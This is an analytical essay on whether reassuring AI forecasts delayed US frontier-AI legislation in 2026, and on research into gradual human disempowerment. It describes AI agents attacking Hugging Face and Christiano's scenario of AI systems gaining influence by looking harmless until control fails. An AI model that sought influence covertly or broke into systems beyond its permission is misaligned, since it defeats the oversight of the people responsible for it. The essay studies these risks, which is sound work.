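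UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who read about imminent AI breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than people who read about distant ones. Even people who were told that human-level AI could arrive within a few years did not change their expectations much or demand new policies. Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, people were slightly more concerned when the date was distant. The critics' argument requires the opposite, though a difference that small may mean nothing. The survey also dates from March 2024, when far fewer people had seen AI do a colleague's work.

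Altman's forecast combines a near date with a calm tone, and no experiment seems to have tested that combination. In a good experiment, researchers would show some people his forecast and others the same facts without the reassurance, ask both groups what they want the government to do, and preferably ask again a month later. By the rule of thumb for clinical trials, detecting a difference between the groups of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,600 people in each group (16/0.1²), which a university could afford.

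Until someone tests this directly, the national trend is the best evidence available. Pew's yearly surveys found about as much concern about AI in June 2026 as in 2025, so a year of calm forecasts from OpenAI did not visibly reduce it. Concern might have risen without those forecasts. But most of the people Pew surveyed had probably never read Altman's blog, and anyone who followed the news in 2026 also heard many warnings.

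### Worry without a law

Americans also say they want AI regulated. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that voters preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban, with negligible differences between the parties. Most of the questions paired each option with the best objection to it, and support for oversight persisted when the pollsters framed the question in other ways. Calm forecasts are another kind of framing, so they probably won't erode support that held up against direct objections.

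Polls on AI are easy to misread. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI* compares two from 2025. In the Ipsos poll, 42 percent of Americans said the benefits of AI outweighed the costs and 41 percent said the opposite, while in Pew's, concerned people outnumbered excited people five to one. Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited, and many did. The two polls also asked about different things, since a person can be nervous about AI and still think it will do more good than harm.

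Public concern about AI has been widespread since 2023, yet by early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of the major bills on frontier AI. Concern was therefore not enough to produce a law, and a fall in concern does not explain the delay.

People may worry about AI but not vote on it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue, although many people expect it to transform work. Politicians can safely ignore a majority that votes on other issues, but this may be changing. The newsletter Transformer already calls the next presidential contest "the AI election" and has published a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

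The dispute over state laws did more visible damage. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal bill overriding state AI laws before persuading Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the idea.

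In July, the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that it would override state laws immediately and permanently, while the private auditors meant to oversee companies' safety work would take years to set up. Scott Peters, a supporter, welcomed uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. In September, Senate negotiators were still trying to combine a federal power to block unsafe models with a clause overriding state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

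Peters's phrase is almost the same as the one OpenAI used in its November post. The phrase was common in Washington long before that, so the resemblance doesn't show that he got it from the company. But if the post did slow federal regulation, its argument about state laws is far more likely to have been the cause than its sentence about daily life, because the argument identified which clause legislators should fight over.

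Meanwhile, party leaders were holding up AI bills. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed part of the difficulty to President Trump's opposition to regulation. Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

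The delay that critics complain about is mostly federal, since some states have already acted. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None kept the contentious clause that would have overridden stronger state laws.

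| | Sponsors | Who evaluates the models | What a company would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan, a Democrat | Independent organizations | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organizations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government staff inside the companies | Meet government standards before using a model, even internally |

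The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also allow the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research, which OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to achieve.

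Two of these ideas, which some members of Congress now favor, are roughly what Altman proposed three and a half years earlier. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement closely resembles the licensing he recommended to the Senate in 2023 and called disastrous in 2025. The limit on capability growth resembles the annual limit in "Governance of superintelligence".

Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. In 18 months, AI's capability would grow nearly threefold if it doubled every year and 64-fold if it doubled every three months. The draft suits the slower rate much better, and to that extent its sponsors are relying on a gradual transition too.

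A law with the same 18-month delay would have had to pass Congress by January 2025 to be fully in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Altman didn't publish "The Gentle Singularity" until June 2025, so the essay can't be why no such law was in force. A delay caused by reassurance now would matter much more, because a bill that passes in January 2027 would apply fully only from July 2028, which is later than the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher.

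### Incidents and warnings in 2026

The sponsors often cite incidents when explaining their bills. LawAI reports that Trahan decided to support a federal bill because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. In July, members of both parties cited the attack on Hugging Face when they proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that the same attack led Rep. Suhas Subramanyam to seek containment rules in the FRONTIER Act.

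In November, Rep. Sara Jacobs said that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

Warnings from inside the industry also mattered. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement asking the government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill on monitoring self-improving AI as a direct response to that statement. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cited rogue agents and warnings from experts and executives, and was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Targeted News Service carried his announcement of the MONITOR Act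 on December 3.

This is some of the critics' best evidence. If warnings from AI companies encourage legislators to act, reassurance from the same companies could plausibly slow them down.

Warnings alone achieved little in 2023. Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing that May, and leading scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Congress passed no licensing law that year or in 2025, when Altman sounded much calmer. The bills with real powers came in 2026, after AI agents had broken into another company's systems. Altman was alternating between reassurance and alarm at the time. The incidents seem to have mattered more than any executive's tone, but three episodes are too few to establish a pattern, and in 2026 the incidents and the warnings came together.

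The White House changed its position even faster than Congress. On September 29, in the same month that he spoke of a hoax, Trump signed an accord on frontier model safety with the heads of the leading AI companies. By early December, a White House group called the SI Force had given developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement in effect formalizes what the administration already does.

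A critic could accept all this and still object to waiting for incidents, because rules passed after an attack come too late for its victims, and a bad enough attack might leave nobody able to write any. That is a good argument for legislating early, but it doesn't show that the calm forecasts caused Congress to delay.

### What can be said for a calm forecast

Altman may simply believe his forecast. He has expected a quiet beginning since 2023. OpenAI's November post predicted that daily life would feel constant, but a few paragraphs later it called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic, a warning that a company interested only in reassuring people would have left out.

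Legislators can also write better laws when they are calm. A legislature that acts in the week after an attack might ban whatever technology was in the news, or give an agency the power to shut down AI systems without deciding who can appeal. Jacobs and her co-sponsors promise due process as well as oversight, and it takes time to work out what due process means for a model that thousands of businesses use. If the transition is gradual, the government can hire evaluators, find out which tests predict harm and tighten its standards as it learns. OpenAI's November post gave building codes and cybersecurity as examples, both of which took many years to develop.

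These are reasons for steady preparation, however, and a calm forecast supports preparation only if somebody starts it early. Let p be the probability that the transition turns out not to be manageable, L the loss that good rules would then prevent, and C the cost of having the rules. The rules are worth having if

pL > C

If a disaster would do a hundred times as much harm as the rules that would prevent it, the rules are justified whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. Towns have fire codes even though most houses never burn down. So a person can agree with Altman that living through the singularity will "probably" feel manageable and still want strict rules in place beforehand.

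Anyone asking for minimal regulation therefore needs a separate argument, either that the rules wouldn't work (a small L) or that they would hold back too many useful products (a large C). OpenAI made a version of the first argument when it doubted that typical regulation could do much about fast-moving superintelligence. Legislators can examine such arguments for each bill, and their conclusions may well differ between a license for every advanced model and a requirement to report incidents.

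Critics who want to prove that these predictions reassure people are more likely to find good evidence in meetings than in essays. It would be strong evidence if a senator cited a company's gradual forecast as the reason for opposing the MONITOR Act, or if a lobbying paper argued for a longer phase-in on the grounds that daily life stays the same. If the three bills come to a vote, that will be a good time to look for such evidence.

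## How a transition that feels normal could weaken human control

The attack on Hugging Face got Congress's attention partly because anyone could see that something had gone wrong. Some researchers worry that people could slowly lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments while daily life stayed comfortable, and that no such incident might ever occur to alert them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment and argue that it could be permanent, even if AI never made a sudden leap. By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which quotes a researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem".

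### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. People control them directly to some extent, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The people who run institutions also need other people. A company needs staff, a film studio needs writers and an audience, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a ruler who cares nothing for the public has to keep it healthy, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate.

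AI could remove much of institutions' need for people's work. Once it does a job better and more cheaply than a person, an employer who keeps the person on may lose customers to one who doesn't. Ministries and armies face the same pressure. Managers can bring about this change by each making a sensible choice, without anyone planning the outcome or any AI system seeking power. But as people's work matters less, leaders lose one of their main reasons to look after them, and people have to rely more on their votes and purchases to influence institutions.

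Culture could drift for a similar reason. In the past, a group whose beliefs left its members unable to work or feed themselves fell behind its neighbors. If AI did the work, such beliefs could spread without holding the group back. AI might also be producing most of what people read and watch.

Losing human control in one area can weaken it in the others. Companies that earn more from automation can lobby for laws that favor it. Those laws lead to more automation, and people who have come to see human decisions as slow and unreliable are less likely to object.

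David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours that people could lose control of their future even if every AI system faithfully followed the instructions of the group operating it.

### A state that lives on AI taxes

*Position* (2026), a different paper that proposes taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, compares this future to states funded by oil. A government funded by oil has less reason to please its citizens than one that taxes their wages. The paper says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for the last two. An accurate description of Saudi Arabia would support the argument better, since many Saudis live comfortably but can't vote their rulers out.

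Suppose a democratic country gets 90 percent of its revenue from workers and 10 percent from AI companies. As AI takes over more work, tax from workers falls by 3 percent a year, while tax from AI companies grows by 30 percent a year. The table sets the first year's budget at 100. The last column gives hypothetical examples of what voters might notice.

| Year | Tax from workers | Tax from AI companies | AI companies' share | What voters notice |
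|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% | Very little |
| 3 | 82 | 22 | 21% | Income tax rates fall |
| 6 | 75 | 48 | 39% | People with fewer hours of work get a monthly payment |
| 9 | 68 | 106 | 61% | Hospital waits get shorter, and data centers no longer need local hearings |
| 12 | 62 | 233 | 79% | A teachers' strike collapses because AI tutors take the classes |
| 15 | 57 | 512 | 90% | The monthly payment rises again, and no major party proposes higher taxes on AI |

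The budget grows every year, and AI companies' share of it never rises by more than about seven percentage points at once. Most of the changes are popular. The unpopular ones affect teachers or people who live near a data center, and everyone else has little reason to object. Someone who objected in year 9 would have to campaign against the money that shortened the hospital waits. Voters also get used to the changes, because they compare each year with the last few.

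Meanwhile, officials' incentives reverse. In year 0, a policy that increases tax revenue from workers by 5 percent brings in 4.5 units, while one that does the same for AI companies brings in 0.5. By year 15, the policy for workers brings in 2.9 and the one for companies 25.6. Even an honest finance minister who only wanted to pay for hospitals would choose the policy for workers in year 0 and the one for companies in year 15.

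Changing course also gets harder. The government would have to collect 27 percent more from workers to do without the companies' money in year 3. In year 15, it would have to collect about ten times as much, from people who earn less than before.

*Position* recommends that governments pass its proposed tax before they lose the incentive to help citizens. The tax would fund support for citizens, but it would also make government budgets more dependent on AI, so it wouldn't solve the problem alone. Norway is a more encouraging precedent. It was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still needs its citizens to work.

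*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that governments tend to respond to visible collapses and neglect slow erosion. In its scenario, elections continue for decades while representatives approve what algorithms recommend. A teachers' strike in year 12 might get a week of news coverage, but a shift in the tax base probably wouldn't.

### Christiano's earlier version

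Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019) describes a similar future, in which AI greatly increases people's ability to get whatever they can measure. For example, someone can find out by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It is much harder to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano thought failure would probably look more like this than like a sudden takeover by a malicious AI.

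Christiano argued that as AI gets better at hitting measurable targets, those targets become worse measures of what people care about. Police forces could reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and legislation could make voters feel that their problems were being solved when they weren't. For a while people would notice and choose better measures, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct. He expected that people "really will be getting richer for a while" and that there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

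The second half of his post describes a more dramatic failure. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, which they would at first gain by being useful and looking harmless. If people fixed every small failure efficiently, they might never see a medium-sized one that warned them of something worse. Later, during a war or a cyberattack, many automated systems might fail together. People could also lose control without any disaster, and military leaders might one day give an order and find that it wasn't carried out.

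Christiano was describing a world in which people had failed to align AI with what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even without that failure, which makes their claim broader and harder to defend.

### Why comfort is weak evidence

Christiano's scenario requires AI to be widely used, which he wrote is less likely the faster AI develops. In a very fast takeoff, the same problems would occur inside one laboratory. Gradual disempowerment is therefore mainly a risk of the transition Altman predicts, in which people adopt AI step by step because each step helps them. If the steps were painful, people would be more likely to stop adopting it.

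A comfortable transition can't tell us much about whether this is happening. Let D mean that people are losing control and C that life feels comfortable. By Bayes' rule, noticing that life is comfortable changes the odds of D like this:

new odds = old odds × P(C | D) / P(C | not D)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that people are gradually losing control to AI. If a comfortable decade is 80 percent likely when they are and 90 percent likely when they aren't, living through one lowers that estimate only to 9 percent. The same decade would lower the estimated chance of a violent takeover much more. Still, comfort isn't evidence for gradual disempowerment, and treating it that way would make the theory impossible to refute.

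### Whether votes and property would protect people

Tom Davidson, who worked on both of Forethought's papers about automated AI research, wrote one of the most detailed critiques, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that they would still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from cheap copies would push those wages down, and governments could tax more than half of the remaining wages. People would also still be buying films and news, so companies would still have to make what people like.

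Defenders of the theory answer that property is only as safe as the government that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can still work, but if people could no longer earn wages, anyone who lost their property or monthly payment would have nothing to fall back on. Formal ownership can also give the owner very little control. British tax officials, for example, collect money in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it.

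AI could influence votes by making voters' beliefs easier to change. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models political elites who need majority approval for their policies. When persuasion gets easier, a single elite gains from keeping the public closely divided, because it then has to change few minds to get whichever majority it needs next. With two competing elites, the result is less clear, because rivalry can also encourage each to unite the public around views that its opponent would find hard to change. The model shows how people could keep their votes and lose much of their influence, but it doesn't measure how persuasive AI is.

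Davidson agrees that wages could disappear and that governments could then neglect most citizens, but he expects power to pass to a few owners, executives and officials. His strongest point is that it is hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose control as well, unless their AI was misaligned. He guesses that everyone losing control of well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

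I think that distinction matters for predicting the end state, but most people would have lost their influence either way. It also affects the remedy, because if a few dozen people hold the power, the public can at least name them and demand it back.

### Whether AI could warn people in time

Davidson also expects people to have truthful AI advisers. If a policy were going to leave the president or a company's shareholders powerless, their advisers would tell them, and they would have good reason to change it. He thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could even increase people's control over their lives, because AI might carry out their wishes more competently than human officials do.

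One difficulty is that a government's AI adviser may serve the government as an institution, and a company's may serve the company's growth. An official who asked such a system how to reduce the institution's power might not get much help.

People may also prefer advisers that flatter them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's models for signs that users were letting AI distort what they believed, valued or did. Anthropic reports that users tended to rate such conversations favorably at the time, but poorly when they seemed to have acted on them. These conversations were becoming more common, for reasons that aren't clear. Anthropic believes the vast majority of AI use is beneficial, so this is a warning about what people like to hear, but little evidence of how much influence they have lost.

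Even when a warning is truthful, following it may slow a company's growth. Suppose two companies of equal size are run largely by AI. The first tells its AI to grow as fast as possible, and the second adds that people must be able to understand and reverse every major decision. If the first grows by 10 percent a year and the second by 8 percent, the second will be 31 percent smaller than the first after twenty years. It could probably survive that, but if the safeguard cut its growth to 5 percent, it would be 61 percent smaller and might not survive.

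A law that applied to both companies would remove the disadvantage at home, though foreign rivals could still gain. Davidson thinks coordination would be fairly easy, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and superhuman AI advisers could help them bargain. The slow progress of AI legislation in 2026 makes me less confident of that, but the people negotiating it didn't have such advisers.

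### Competition and public backlash

Competition has moved power between people for centuries. Wiblin quotes Duvenaud's example of English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. A skeptic can reply that when factories replaced estates, the wealth went to other people, and human beings still ran the country.

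The reply to the skeptic is that every earlier winner needed people. Factory owners needed workers, who could strike, and governments later needed mass armies. AI could be the first competitor to win without people. Competitive pressure might begin before AI replaces anyone, because people using AI would first compete against people who don't. *Who's in Charge?* argues that if teams using AI won while their output drifted from what people value, important work could drift from it too.

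History also suggests that people resist losing power. England's kings took on a ceremonial role only after violent conflict, in which Parliament's supporters beheaded one king in 1649 and drove another from the throne in 1688. Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that gradual scenarios treat technology as determining what society does. In his view, they include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out the protests, strikes and political movements that could reverse it. He expects major conflict, perhaps even before advanced AI arrives, because people will act on what they think is coming.

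Events in 2026 give Jedlička some support. Local opposition stopped data centers, and polls found large majorities worried about AI. But Christiano had allowed for a backlash in 2019. He expected populist movements that sensed something was wrong but aimed at the wrong targets, and he thought countries that seriously slowed AI down would fall behind economically and militarily. In the tax example, a backlash in year 3 could work well, but one in year 15 would threaten the protesters' own monthly payments. Jedlička has shown that the slide isn't inevitable, but not that it's unlikely.

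Because the pace is slow, Davidson would put off most of the work on this problem. He expects people to understand it better once it starts and to have better AI to help them. Waiting makes sense if the early stages are easy to see, and it is much safer if someone is measuring how much control people have lost. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control could go undetected until people have already given up their authority.

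### Attempts to measure lost influence

A theory that predicts comfort, growth and regular elections is hard to test, and researchers don't yet agree on what to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI doesn't meet this definition by itself. People depend on power grids, for instance, but can still vote out the officials who regulate the grids. The definition doesn't specify which kinds of influence matter, or whose, and measurement can't settle those questions.

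In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) look at which groups can settle a decision. For example, in a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a decision, so there are ten smallest winning groups. If AI systems take three of the five seats, one of those ten groups consists entirely of AI systems, and none consists entirely of people. The two remaining people can still speak and vote, but they need the vote of at least one AI system to win.

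The two RAND researchers describe three ways to reach this point. An organization can remove people from decisions, add AI systems to those decisions, or let AI choose the options that people vote on. The last is easy to miss. If an AI assistant drafts every proposal, a committee of five people keeps all its votes but may never see the proposal it would have liked best. In the researchers' model, the process ends with a single group deciding everything.

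*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) applies a similar idea to one person who relies on AI advice. Its index is

disempowerment = value attainable alone − expected value with the AI

Both values are based on the person's original goals. If someone could have achieved 60 points' worth of those goals alone and can now expect 45, the index is 15. If the advice helps, the index is negative. The model leaves out changes in the person's goals, so it can't detect the cultural drift that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Detecting an adviser that persuaded someone to want less would require a different test.

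Most available figures measure how much people use AI, which is simpler than measuring how much control they keep. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that such figures don't separate uses of AI that strengthen people from uses that weaken them. For example, a programmer who lets AI write all her code may have more control over what she builds than before. The post suggests asking whether people can predict what a system will do, and testing whether human reviewers are a real check by sending them bad AI decisions to see if they object.

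### What AI leaders say about it

Altman and Pachocki raised a related concern on June 8, 2026, in "Built for broad benefit", where they wrote for OpenAI that automating everything "would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous." They want people to set the direction, weigh tradeoffs and decide what is worth doing. They also want widely distributed power, a personal AGI for everyone on Earth, and an international organization that could help slow frontier development when necessary.

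This is a sensible answer to part of the problem, since a personal AGI might give people the kind of representative Davidson has in mind. But if nobody needs the people who decide what is worth doing, they could easily lose that role. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this arrangement, in which people formally make the decisions but contribute little that others depend on.

The same plan lists an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals. The two men expected AI systems to do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, working alongside its own researchers. They also expected AI research done by AI to set the pace of progress within a few years. They promise that the system will stay steerable and accountable. Even so, the company intends to automate much of the work that will determine how fast everyone else has to adapt. Its November proposal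 to limit how intelligent AI becomes wouldn't necessarily keep human control from weakening, because a state could come to depend on taxes from AI without anyone building superintelligence.

Amodei has worried more openly about a few people, including people like himself, gaining too much power. Fortune (2026) quotes him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with power concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident". In his January essay, which Kahn quotes, he doubted whether social and political systems were ready for the power they were about to receive. Both remarks fit Davidson's forecast, in which some people keep control, better than one in which everybody loses it.

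### Signs that people are losing influence

The same change can be healthy or harmful depending on what comes with it, so a good indicator has to distinguish healthy cases from harmful ones. Some of the indicators below could use existing records, while others would need new tests.

| What to measure | Healthy adaptation | Loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of income | It falls, but most people own part of what replaces their work | It falls, and a few people own nearly everything |
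| Government revenue | No small group of companies could stop the budget | Ministers can't afford to offend a few AI companies |
| Review of AI decisions | Reviewers catch errors that testers have planted | Reviewers approve almost everything |
| Public opposition | A lasting majority can change a policy | Officials agree with the majority but see no alternative |
| Reversing a delegation | Staff can take the work back at a bearable cost | Nobody remembers how to do it |

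Labor's share of income is the easiest measure to follow, but it could mislead on its own. It would fall in a country where everyone lived well on dividends and still controlled the government. It could also stay high for years after AI had begun to draft most laws. The recent shortage of junior office jobs doesn't show that people are losing political influence, though it could eventually leave fewer people able to take work back from AI.

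The ability to reverse a delegation seems the most informative, because it affects whether a loss is permanent. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations check whether they could restore human decisions, which requires keeping skills and institutional knowledge that can fade quickly. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study of doctors who examined patients' bowels with AI's help for 12 weeks. When they had to work without it, their rate of finding precancerous growths was 21 percent lower.

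The paper's model predicts that skills hold up until AI reaches a critical level of ability and then collapse, and that doing a fifth of tasks without AI would preserve most of those skills. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but an organization could easily try the remedy. A benefits office could have its staff decide a random fifth of claims without AI, and all claims for one week each year. If the backlog from that week grew every year, the office would be losing its ability to do the work without AI, even if claimants were happier with the service than ever.
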